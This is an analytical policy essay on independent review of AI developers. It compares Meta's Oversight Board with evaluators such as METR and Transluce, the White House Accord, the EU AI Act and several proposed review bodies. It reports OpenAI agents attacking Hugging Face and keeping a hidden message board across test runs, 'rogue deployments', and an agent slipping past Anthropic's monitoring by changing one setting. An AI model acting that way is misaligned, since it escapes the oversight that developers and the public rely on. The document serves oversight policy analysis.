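Meta's Oversight Board publishes the reasons for its decisions, which makes its work easier to judge. Meta, then called Facebook, set up the Board after years of criticism over what it removed from its platforms and what it left up. A 2019 charter sets out the Board's powers, and a separate trust pays its costs so that Meta can't simply stop paying when it loses a case. Meta put $130 million into the trust at the start and promised another $150 million in 2022.

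Users who disagree with Meta's final decision on a post can appeal to the Board, and Meta can refer cases itself. A panel of Board members checks the post against Meta's rules and international human rights law. The Board regularly cites the Human Rights Committee's general comment on free expression, which isn't binding on governments but has helped determine what Meta must allow. Meta has promised to restore or remove posts as the Board rules, unless doing so would break the law. The Board can also recommend policy changes, which Meta must respond to publicly but can refuse.

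A case from Cambodia shows the difference. In 2023 the Board ruled that Meta should remove a video in which the prime minister, Hun Sen, threatened his political opponents with violence, and recommended suspending his accounts for at least six months. Meta took down the video but declined to suspend the accounts. A suspension would have had effects beyond one speech, on how a head of government communicated with the country and how his government treated Meta.

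*What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* (Yoshino and Lemos, 2026) reports that by July 2026 the Board had issued more than 200 decisions and more than 300 recommendations, and that Meta has adopted roughly 75 per cent of the recommendations "either whole or in part". Yoshino and Lemos are both members of the Board, and the 75 per cent figure is the Board's own count. It treats a small concession the same as a complete change of policy, and it includes changes that Meta might have made anyway. The figure is still hard to dismiss, because it means Meta at least partly accepted more than 200 recommendations that it was free to reject.

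Critics have long argued that the Board's scope is too narrow. Users sent it more than a million appeals in 2021, and it published 20 decisions. It mostly judges whether a particular post should stay up, but the ranking systems that determine how many people see a post may matter much more. In 2021 the Board complained that Meta hadn't been fully forthcoming about "cross-check", an internal system that gave celebrities and politicians extra protection from having their posts removed. A reviewer that relies on the company for information can decide hundreds of cases without learning about the system that produced them.

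The Board also depends on Meta for money. Meta can't take back what it has put into the trust, but the trust will eventually spend it, and then the Board will need more from the company it judges. The Board laid off some of its staff in 2024. Members often overrule Meta, so it would be unfair to infer that they go easy on it, but those who want the Board to exist in ten years have a reason to avoid a fight that would make Meta stop paying.

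### The changes of January 2025

On 7 January 2025 Meta announced that it would replace its fact-checking programme in the United States with Community Notes, in which users add context to one another's posts. It also loosened its rules on hateful speech, particularly about immigration and gender, and said its automated systems would focus on the most serious violations. These changes affected far more posts than all the Board's decisions combined.

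The Board at first welcomed Meta's plan to revise its approach to fact-checking. In April 2025, in its first decisions to deal with the changes, it criticised Meta for announcing them hastily and outside the company's usual procedure, and for not saying publicly whether the company had examined the human rights risks beforehand. It asked Meta to assess those risks. By March 2026 the Board was warning about the human rights risks of introducing Community Notes worldwide.

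Meta didn't break any promise to the Board by doing this. Meta can't amend the charter without the agreement of the Board and the trustees, but it can change its content rules alone, and the Board has to judge posts partly against the current version of those rules. A panel that reviewed an AI developer against the developer's own safety framework would be in the same position.

Human rights law gave the Board an outside standard that Meta couldn't change. The Board could say that Meta's new rules fell short of it, just as the Human Rights Committee could say that a German law did. But this was only advice, so Meta was free to keep the rules.

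### The case for similar boards at AI companies

Yoshino and Lemos think AI companies should set up independent bodies of this kind before a disaster forces them to. They accept that legislation is necessary but argue that a standing body could respond sooner, because by the time lawmakers have dealt with one generation of technology, companies will always have moved on to the next.

They ask for three things. The overseers must be independent of the company, make binding decisions and control their own membership. The standards must be "beyond the company's power to change out of day-to-day convenience". And the body must publish its decisions and the company's responses, so that outsiders can criticise both and later decisions can build on earlier ones. In practice, the body would need irrevocable funding, and its members would come from around the world, serve fixed, staggered terms and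 be removable only for cause. The company would have to respond even to advice it rejects.

By these criteria, they find Anthropic's arrangements innovative but insufficient. They criticise the secrecy of its Long-Term Benefit Trust and the trustees' one-year terms, and point out that nobody enforces the "constitution" the company published to set out how its Claude models should behave. A body that made specific decisions and explained them would at least let outsiders see whether the company keeps to its stated values.

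Yoshino and Lemos's case is weakest where it compares Meta's decisions with those of AI developers. They acknowledge that content moderation is different from AI governance, but they think the problem of restraining private power is the same. Meta loses almost nothing by restoring a single post, and it can take the post down again if the Board was wrong. A developer that delays a model may lose its lead, and one that releases the model's weights can't get them back. Meta's compliance with the Board on posts is therefore little evidence of whether a company would obey an order costing it several billion dollars. It is better evidence for the many smaller decisions developers also make, such as when to ban a user or what a model should refuse to discuss.

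Their article doesn't discuss the January 2025 changes, and it lists Meta's community standards as an example of standards a company has committed to in advance. After those changes, Meta's own rules seem too easy to change to serve as such a standard. Their other suggestion, international human rights law, works better because no company can rewrite it, but it offers little guidance on how securely a developer should store a model's weights.

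### What separates the four reviewers

The table compares the four arrangements on the three possible sources of authority, and on whether someone outside could punish a company.

| Reviewer | Reporting review | Pronouncements | Custodial standing | Outside sanction | Recorded results |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| INPO | Peers inspect each plant, about every 17 months in 1991 | Performance objectives above the legal minimum | The utilities founded it to set and police standards | The NRC can close a plant, and the insurer considers ratings | Far fewer shutdowns, but INPO's share of the credit is unclear |
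| Responsible Care | Annual self-assessment, with outside certification from 2005 | Codes of management practice | A trade association that also defends its members' interests | None specific to the code | Mixed early effects, and none detected from certification |
| GNI | Independent assessment every two to three years | Shared principles and guidelines | Companies and outside groups founded it together | None | Every company passed, and the effect on conduct is unknown |
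| Oversight Board | No regular review, only cases and policy questions | Published decisions and recommendations | A charter that Meta can't amend alone | None specific to its rulings | About 75 per cent of recommendations at least partly adopted, by its own count |

Regular reporting can't explain much of the difference, since Responsible Care's members reported every year and didn't pollute less as a result. Pronouncements don't explain it either, because all four bodies had detailed texts. The Oversight Board's appointments are the most carefully protected, and Meta complies with its rulings on posts, but that protection didn't give the board a say before Meta's largest policy change in years.

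Of the four, only INPO has a regulator directly backing it. King and Lenox infer that self-regulation may need explicit sanctions from "informed outsiders", people independent of the industry who know enough to tell a good company from a bad one. Responsible Care later brought in outside auditors but added little penalty, and researchers found no improvement. This gives some support to the view that sanctions matter, though the auditors might have achieved more by measuring emissions instead of procedures.

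Part of INPO's influence came from a regulator's power to coerce, so its record doesn't clearly show how much authority it had on its own. Utilities may have acted on its advice because they respected experienced inspectors, because they feared the NRC, or both. Which motive was stronger may not matter much for safety, but it matters to an AI developer's panel that hopes to copy INPO. The panel could reproduce the inspections, the ratings and the private meeting of chief executives and still lack the threat that made Peach Bottom's owners listen.

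The lack of competition between utilities would be even harder to copy, because AI developers are fighting over the same customers.

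## Who reviews frontier AI developers now, and on what authority?

In December 2026 no permanent panel reviewed frontier AI developers the way the Human Rights Committee reviews states. A few research groups worked inside Anthropic and OpenAI, on terms each company had negotiated with them. Six companies had promised the White House they would hire auditors. The European Commission had gained enforcement powers in August, and several American states had passed laws. Researchers outside the companies graded what the companies published. The most active reviewer was METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests what AI models can do and how dangerous they might be.

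### Outside reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are the closest thing to a reporting review. METR reads a fuller version than the public gets, asks questions and publishes its opinion. For a pilot in 2025, Anthropic gave METR internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees. When METR reviewed part of the February 2026 report, it also had five passages Anthropic had removed from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions.

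METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on whether the model Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work, and had access to the unredacted text. METR also assessed how much Anthropic had redacted and whether it agreed with Anthropic's public reasons for the redactions.

This access made a difference with the August 2026 report. In the public version, Anthropic reported that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the version METR read was more tentative. Its central estimate was just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it considered a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 on one leading indicator from the private figures, and thought "roughly two" would have been a more informative description.

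Anthropic's public wording matched its central estimate, but a reader could have taken it to mean 1.3. METR could correct that impression only because it had seen the private version, and readers still have to trust METR on the figures. METR sometimes objects to Anthropic's methods without rejecting its conclusions. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, summarises one METR review as questioning the method but affirming that the risk is low.

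SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, has less freedom. It is reviewing the August report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons but needs Anthropic's approval to publish its review, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. If SecureBio publishes a favourable review, readers won't know whether Anthropic would have approved an unfavourable one. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after this review.

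### Four companies in one study

In March 2026 a METR researcher spent three weeks inside Anthropic trying to get past some of the systems that monitor the company's own AI agents. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) calls this the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer's internal systems. The assessment uncovered several previously unknown vulnerabilities.

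In May, METR published a much broader study, its frontier risk report, with the cooperation of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI. It examined whether models could start a "rogue deployment", in which AI agents run without the company's knowledge or permission. METR concluded that models at all four companies could start at least a minimal rogue deployment, according to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*.

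No law made the four companies take part, and the findings must have been unwelcome to them. Reporting on them together, as METR did, probably helped, because no company had to admit the weakness while its rivals kept quiet. The study also showed that the problem was common to the industry, which a review of a single company can't do.

### The July 2026 incident as a test

Two months after the report came out, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. METR had warned of roughly this kind of behaviour, and OpenAI had taken part in the study. But the warning was general, and it evidently didn't help OpenAI's engineers interpret the unauthorised traffic they had seen in May. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe how the agents communicated across test runs that were supposed to be separate. Their message board disappeared when OpenAI rebuilt a service they relied on, but within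 days they had set up another.

OpenAI had no embedded evaluator at the time. An evaluator might have noticed the message board, or might have misread the traffic as the engineers did. Anthropic's experience doesn't settle which is more likely. The company found its own break-ins by searching its transcripts after METR's assessment in March, but METR had been testing different systems.

OpenAI then invited two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, to spend two days at the company investigating. It invited them back twice, for six days in all, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). (The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI.) The investigators couldn't query the model involved or directly access the infrastructure data, as Charnock and colleagues note. There was far too much material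 for three people to read, so they had AI agents do much of the analysis. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, wrote afterwards that the agents' work was often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand.

The investigators published their findings, so the public has an account of the incident that OpenAI didn't write. But OpenAI decided whether there would be an investigation and how long it would last. METR could not investigate OpenAI without an invitation, whereas the Committee against Torture can review a state that has never sent it a report.

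The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the UN General Assembly established, published a brief on the incident on 21 September. The panel concluded that stopping this attack gave no assurance that people could keep control of more capable systems. Unlike METR, it has a public mandate, but it can't send anyone into a company's offices.

### What became of the September pledges

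In September 2026, Dario Amodei pledged that Anthropic would give a team of outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access so that they could check whether the company followed its own safety practices, report incidents and help assess how it trained its models. Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI days later. Amodei said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised its evaluators "editorial independence".

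In private, both companies were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October, according to two people who knew about the negotiations and were cited in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. The companies feared that evaluators would take trade secrets to a rival. They discussed having employees watch the evaluators and banning anyone embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. Employees might speak less openly to evaluators with a colleague watching, and the ban would make it harder to compare companies.

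Anthropic told Reuters that this account didn't accurately describe all of its discussions. OpenAI said it wanted only to redact confidential information from reports, not to approve their full text. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI had also published its own principles for assessors, which include giving a company time to fix problems before publication.

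In September, Anthropic announced that Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consultancy Accenture, would be its first embedded evaluator, though they were still working out the terms. On 15 October, Anthropic announced a more complete arrangement with METR in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Anthropic gave six METR employees company computers, office space and about the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams have. They are not allowed to see customer data, legally privileged documents or details of the models' architecture.

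Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. It can require redactions in narrow categories agreed beforehand, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted material. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic compared the arrangement to bank supervision, in which examiners work permanently inside the largest banks.

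Bank examiners work for the government, though, and a bank can't ask them to leave. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, September 2026) argued that METR couldn't be one because it had too few staff, wasn't independent enough, and had no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that the shared research centre it works from also hosts some of those employees. The rules for financial auditors would probably treat some ties like these as conflicts of interest.

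The staffing problem may be the easiest to solve, because METR raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026. METR's dependence on Anthropic's permission is harder to fix, since neither more money nor stricter rules on friendships would change it. Ending the arrangement after a critical report would embarrass Anthropic, especially with Amodei's promise on record, but would have no other obvious drawback for the company.

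OpenAI announced four assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks. Apollo Research will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it. METR will assess alignment and monitoring during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, but it will also publish its findings.

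The terms differ between assessors. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes giving its staff six weeks of access, starting in early December, to a handful of models, selected tests and a large number of transcripts. They can read the models' raw chains of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers. OpenAI must approve each team member and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce accepts no payment and says its access is not "employee-like".

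Transluce controls its report, but OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information, and Transluce can't publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This is a serious gap, because much of the concern since July has been about what models do inside the company before release. The OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, which can stop a release, will receive the complete findings, so it may learn of a problem that the public doesn't. Transluce can also take disputes over access or redactions to the committee.

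Apollo Research has longer, about four months, but OpenAI can withhold information for reasons of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't pre-approved contacts the assessors, the assessors must tell the company before having a substantive conversation, so employees can't easily complain to Apollo in confidence. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no assessor could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

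Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks that OpenAI chose credible partners and deserves some credit for doing this voluntarily, but that the programme doesn't meet Altman's promise. He also notes that OpenAI presented the programme as part of its commitments under the White House Accord and didn't mention the promise. By December, Anthropic had largely done what it pledged with one evaluator, and OpenAI had begun something narrower. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft had expressed general support for embedded assessments, but neither company seems to have started one.

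### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's preferred term for AI. The text is about a page long. National Law Review describes its four layers:

1. Each company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including whether they might hack into systems in unintended ways.
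2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports of both internal and external auditors, and ensures that the company deals with the problems.

The Accord is voluntary. It contains no penalties, names no agency to supervise the companies, and doesn't require anyone to publish an audit. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

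At the White House, Mark Zuckerberg presented the layers of auditing as a way to build public confidence that the technology works as intended, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. There is a reasonable case for an agreement like this, because it puts outside assessment and board oversight in writing for six competitors at once and leaves the technical details to people who can change them when the models change. The signatories accepted that it might make sense to turn the measures into law "over time".

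Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the Accord doesn't define who may carry out an assessment or what independence requires. A company could hire a firm to audit controls it had helped design, agree on a narrow scope, and publish a favourable result. Another company could pay for a rigorous investigation, and both would have kept the same promise. Desai runs a firm that sells accredited AI assessments, so she would benefit from stricter rules about who is qualified. Her objection is still correct, and the contrast between METR's terms at Anthropic and Transluce's at OpenAI shows how widely the meaning of "independent evaluator" can vary.

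The administration has since set dates at a meeting with the companies on 3 December. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the companies agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. They are to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, and "will aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by the same date.

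OpenAI and Anthropic already have evaluators at work. Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI don't appear to have named an auditor by early December, and the Accord sets no consequence for missing the deadline. Trump has put Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, in charge of a federal unit on superintelligence, but iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* reports that the unit's task is to coordinate the government's efforts to keep America in the lead. That gives Clayton little reason to delay an American company's model over a late audit.

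### What the law requires

The EU has the strongest powers. Its AI Act has imposed duties on providers of general-purpose AI models since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce those duties since 2 August 2026. Providers of models with "systemic risk", the Act's category for the most capable models, must evaluate the models, reduce their risks, secure them and report serious incidents.

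The Commission can review a model without the developer's consent. Article 91 lets it demand documents. Article 92 lets it evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and require access to the model and its source code. Article 93 lets it ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The maximum fine under article 101 is 3 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, 3 per cent would be $1.5 billion.

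The Act also provides for a scientific panel of independent experts, whom the Commission selects. The panel can send the Commission a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a systemic risk, and the Commission can then investigate. Like a treaty committee, the panel is independent and has its basis in the founding text, but it doesn't review each company in turn. By December the Commission had held its enforcement powers for only four months, too short a time to judge how it will use them.

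A company can show that it complies with the Act by following a code of practice. The code, as quoted by Charnock and colleagues, requires signatories to ensure that "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" conduct model evaluations, but the company still chooses the evaluators. Signing the code is voluntary. Meta said in July 2025 that it wouldn't sign, but the Act still applies to it.

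California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. Developers must disclose the extent to which they used outside evaluators, but they don't have to use any. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) note in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that it is legally unclear what counts as a developer violating its own framework.

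A law that fines companies for breaking their own promises also gives them a reason to promise less. Any lawyer would advise a company to keep the document it can be fined for breaking as modest as the law allows. Nathan Calvin, a policy advocate, has accused Anthropic of something like this. According to his account, relayed by Mowshowitz, the company wrote a weaker "frontier compliance framework" alongside its main safety policy, and the framework has no binding provisions on models the company uses internally. Amodei has disputed parts of Calvin's wider criticism.

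The $1 million maximum penalty is tiny for a company as large as Anthropic. A lawsuit may worry managers more, because it can bring internal records into court. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI. According to ITPro, the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said the attack on Hugging Face was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". If these claims hold up, the state will have obtained more detail about OpenAI's failures than any invited evaluator has published.

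New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires large developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours and sets up an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Fines are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Like California's law, the act relies on what developers report about themselves and doesn't require them to let in an outside reviewer.

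Illinois has gone further with SB 315, which requires large frontier developers to hire a third party every year, starting in 2028, to audit their compliance with the law. None of the voluntary arrangements guarantees regular reviews. But the developer hires the auditor, and the audit is about compliance. Like the certifiers of chemical companies, an Illinois auditor could confirm that a company follows its own procedures even if those procedures require very little.

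California legislators have also worked on two bills about reviewers. A 2025 version of SB 813 would have let the state designate private bodies to certify AI models, and AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to register with the state. The state laws could lose much of their effect if Congress overrides them, and a draft federal bill from Anthropic would partly override them.

### Grading companies without their permission

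In a December 2025 study, Stelling and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI graded the published safety frameworks of twelve developers, which didn't require access to any company. They used 65 weighted criteria, which they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. For each of the 780 scores, they gave the relevant quotation, their reasoning and a suggested improvement.

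Anthropic came first with 34 per cent and Cohere last with 8 per cent. The median was 18 per cent. These scores are low partly because the criteria come from industries with decades of practice. To see how much of the standard AI developers already know how to meet, Stelling and colleagues also calculated what a company would score if it matched the best of the twelve on every criterion. It would score 54 per cent, three times the median. The gap was largest for governance, where the median was 20 per cent and the combined best practice reached 75 per cent.

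Every company scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would accept. Many frameworks also used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major decisions, including whether to pause development. This wording makes compliance hard to audit.

Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that the grades have limits. The grades measure what a company has written down, so a careless company with a good document scores higher than a careful one with a thin document. The criteria cover whether a commitment is present but not how good it is, and scoring involves judgement.

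None of the twelve companies seems to have made a substantial public reply. In February 2026, two months after the study, Anthropic, which had scored best, replaced its framework with a version that dropped its unilateral commitment to stop if it couldn't show that the risks were under control. The study had warned that some companies were weakening commitments without clear justification, but this apparently had little influence on Anthropic. Other companies may have quietly used the suggested improvements, though it would be hard to tell.

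### What the reviewers rely on

The table covers reviews that were under way or due to start by the end of January 2027, along with earlier ones that have finished.

| Review | Who chooses the reviewer | What the reviewer may see | Publication without the developer's consent | If the developer disagrees |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| METR inside Anthropic | Anthropic | Roughly what its risk staff see, except customer data, privileged documents and model architecture | Yes, apart from narrow redactions | METR can criticise the redactions publicly |
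| SecureBio at Anthropic | Anthropic | One chapter of the risk report | No | Anthropic can withhold approval |
| METR's study of four companies, May 2026 | The companies agreed to take part | What each company agreed to share | METR published its conclusions | No penalty |
| METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI, July and August 2026 | OpenAI invited them | Six days on site, without the model involved | They published a report | No penalty |
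| Transluce inside OpenAI | OpenAI, which approves each person | A handful of models and selected tests | Yes, apart from redactions and all results on internal-only models | Transluce can go to executives and the safety committee |
| Auditors under the White House Accord | Each company | Not defined | Not defined | The board committee decides, with no penalty |
| EU AI Act | The Commission, which can appoint experts | Documents, models and source code | Yes, within confidentiality rules | Fines, restrictions and appeals in court |
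| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | No outside reviewer required | The state receives incident reports | Developers must publish their own frameworks | Fines |
| SaferAI's grades | SaferAI itself | Published frameworks only | Yes | The developer can ignore them |

METR's work on risk reports comes closest to drawing authority from a reporting review. Anthropic expects METR to read its next report too, and the people writing it know what METR objected to last time. If that changes how they write, METR will have had the effect that Creamer and Simmons describe for states. But METR has reviewed only a few reports, and there seems to be no documented case of a frontier developer delaying a model at an outside evaluator's request. For now, METR's access explains its usefulness better than any deference to its judgement does. That access let it find the 1.97 figure and the holes in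 Anthropic's monitoring.

Soft-law pronouncements have barely begun to matter. Evaluators have written some rules for reviewing, such as the AI Evaluator Forum's minimum conditions for outside assessments, which Transluce will use to describe its terms at OpenAI. But when NPR asked OpenAI about its restrictions, the company said there were currently no standards for embedded evaluations. It may have meant standards accepted across the industry, but that answer would have been difficult to give if any body's pronouncements carried weight. SaferAI's 65 criteria are more ambitious because they define what a good framework contains, but no developer has agreed to them.

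The European Commission has both custodial standing and the power to coerce, because the AI Act appoints it as its enforcer. No developer has irrevocably appointed METR to watch over its safety framework. Amodei named METR as an example of a suitable evaluator, which is closer to a recommendation than an appointment. Transluce gets some standing from OpenAI's safety committee, which is the custodian in that arrangement and can act on findings that Transluce isn't allowed to publish.

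The Accord doesn't yet give its auditors a review cycle, a standard or a custodian from outside the company, and it guarantees neither access nor a penalty. If a company's board wanted a reviewer it would find hard to ignore, it could supply most of these for its own auditor when its committee first meets.

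## How could a standing review body for AI developers be designed?

A company's board can improve its own auditor's terms, but it can't set up a reviewer for its rivals. Six proposals from 2026 describe how outsiders could review all the leading developers. They differ on who should choose and pay the reviewers, what the reviewers should see and publish, and what should happen when a developer rejects their advice.

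### An industry body on the model of FINRA

On 14 July 2026 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called for a US-led Frontier AI Standards Body. As Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy describe the plan in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, developers would submit their models up to thirty days before release. The body would test them for dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive capabilities. Participation would be voluntary at first, then become a condition of releasing a model in the United States once the process had proved effective. Three days after Hassabis published his plan, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar one.

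Both plans take the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) as their model. FINRA is a private organisation that oversees American securities brokers, who fund it. A brokerage that deals with the public generally has to join. FINRA writes rules for its members, examines their records, and can fine, suspend or expel them. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, supervises FINRA, approves its rules and hears appeals. Expulsion usually ends a firm's brokerage business, so FINRA's members have much stronger reasons to obey it than governments have to obey a treaty committee.

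In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024), a federal appeals court held that FINRA probably couldn't expel a firm before the SEC had a chance to review the decision. The court doubted that a private body could exercise so much government power unsupervised. An AI standards body that could keep a model off the American market would probably face the same objection.

Hassabis's body would start without that power, but developers would know it was coming. If they cooperated during the voluntary years, nobody could tell whether they respected the body's judgement or were preparing for cooperation to become mandatory.

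FINRA tries to stay independent of its funders by giving public representatives a majority on its board. Nguyen and colleagues report concerns that this protection weakens over time as those representatives develop interests of their own. They also compare companies that fund their own evaluators to the securities issuers that paid credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. FINRA at least has thousands of members, whereas a body funded equally by five developers would lose a fifth of its income if one left.

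They would therefore split the work. Only funders outside the industry would pay for defining what "safe" means, developers would pay for shared testing tools, and public-interest institutions such as the research organisation RAND would do the testing. This would keep companies from paying for the standards they have to meet, but governments or charities would have to provide the outside funding every year.

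### Who chooses the reviewers?

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill from U.S. Representative Jay Obernolte, would create a market of "independent verification organizations" licensed by a new Under Secretary of Commerce. A developer would have to hire one if, over three years, it had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. Verifiers would have to show that they were independent of the AI industry and submit a plan for assessing a developer.

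The developer would still choose its verifier, so a lenient one might attract more clients. To discourage leniency, the Under Secretary would revoke a verifier's licence if models it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless the verifier had found the problem and recommended an adequate fix.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, doubts that such a market is ready. Its *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (August 2026) proposes that government examiners do all the work at first. Later, each developer would also choose an accredited private verifier for each type of risk. Eventually the developer would choose one private verifier and the government would assign another. If their conclusions differed markedly, further scrutiny would follow, which could expose a lenient verifier. Using two verifiers costs more because both examine the same thing.

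The two plans also differ on whether people can sue the verifiers. Under the FRONTIER Act, a licensed verifier would be immune from nearly all claims over a catastrophe, with an exception for wilful misconduct that caused death or serious injury. ARI would allow limited protection while government examiners work alongside the verifiers, but not once the public depends mainly on the verifiers. ARI is right that immunity removes a reason to be careful. But few small nonprofits could afford the damages from a disaster, so without some protection the verifiers might be large firms with little AI expertise.

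Brundage and colleagues propose that private organisations audit developers and that a nonprofit audit those organisations. The nonprofit would be modelled on the body that inspects the auditors of American public companies. It could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and the government would approve the nonprofit's standards. Standard contract terms would make it harder for developers to shop for a favourable auditor.

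The term sheet from Rosenbacke and colleagues is the proposal closest to a treaty committee. Their panel would have five to seven members from fields such as AI safety, public health, law and institutional investment, but none from a company or fund under review. Members would serve for three years, and only a majority of the other members could remove them. Rosenbacke and colleagues don't specify who would choose the first members, which is a serious gap because the panel needs to look independent.

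### What could they see and publish?

The members of that panel would read developers' public answers to questions such as who can stop a release, without inspecting any models. They would judge whether each answer included a named person, a date, a number, and a way of stopping that somebody had used or tested. Such a panel would be cheap and could start soon, but it would struggle to tell whether a well-written answer was true. Rosenbacke and colleagues also want a separate supervisor inside each company with the power to stop certain actions. They disclose that three of them work on tools for this kind of decision review.

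Charnock and colleagues would give embedded evaluators the same access as a developer's own risk assessment staff, and would require the developer to explain any refusal to provide more information. METR's pilot at Anthropic shows that such access can reveal gaps in monitoring. The monitoring system covered only activity labelled as coming from Anthropic's coding tool, so changing a single setting let an AI agent avoid it entirely. A reviewer who read only the company's description of its monitoring would probably have missed this.

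Even with good access, reviewers have to take some things on trust. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance to show how much, ranging from the lowest, where auditors rely heavily on what the company provides, to the highest, where they could rule out significant deception. The top two levels aren't yet feasible, so Brundage and colleagues recommend the lowest for all frontier AI and the second as a near-term goal for the leading developers.

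Charnock and colleagues want detailed reports published at least once a quarter, with the evaluators controlling the text and the developer limited to narrow redactions. Under the FRONTIER Act, a verifier would send its report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer couldn't soften it first. The developer would then have 30 days to publish a redacted copy, and the Under Secretary could review redactions that looked too broad. Rosenbacke and colleagues would print the company's reply beside the judgement, unchanged, so that readers can compare the two accounts without the company having a veto.

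### What if the developer rejects the advice?

A verifier under the FRONTIER Act would recommend corrections, and the developer would have 14 days to describe what it had done or planned to do about them. The verifier would then have seven days to say whether the response was adequate. A developer that withheld access or failed to reply could be fined up to $1 million a day, but the bill sets no fine for merely rejecting a recommendation. Developers would therefore have to take part in the review, but most of its findings would be advisory.

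If a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, however, the verifier would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model's development or use. A provisional order could last 45 days, and courts generally couldn't review it until the Secretary issued a final one. Under ARI's plan, an emergency order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. ARI also wants developers to stop development or deployment while the adequacy of a safeguard is in dispute, which would let examiners delay a model simply by disagreeing with the developer.

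The table compares the six proposals.

| Proposal | Who chooses the reviewer | Who pays | Access | Publication | If the developer disagrees |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hassabis's standards body | Not settled | The industry | Models, up to 30 days before release | Not settled | No penalty at first, later no US release |
| FRONTIER Act | The developer, from a licensed list | The developer | Records, staff and systems | Redacted report within 30 days | Fines for not cooperating, and emergency orders |
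| ARI | The government, later partly the developer | The government, and developers through a fund the regulator runs | Models and safety practices | Safety frameworks and risk reports, but most research filings stay secret | Government penalties and emergency orders |
| Brundage and colleagues | Usually the developer, under standard terms | Developers for now, with other models to explore | Deep, depending on the level of assurance | Standardised report, with redactions | Auditors have no power over developers |
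| Charnock and colleagues | Developer and evaluator agree | No pay that depends on the findings | The same as internal risk staff | Detailed report at least quarterly | Appeal to the board, then the government |
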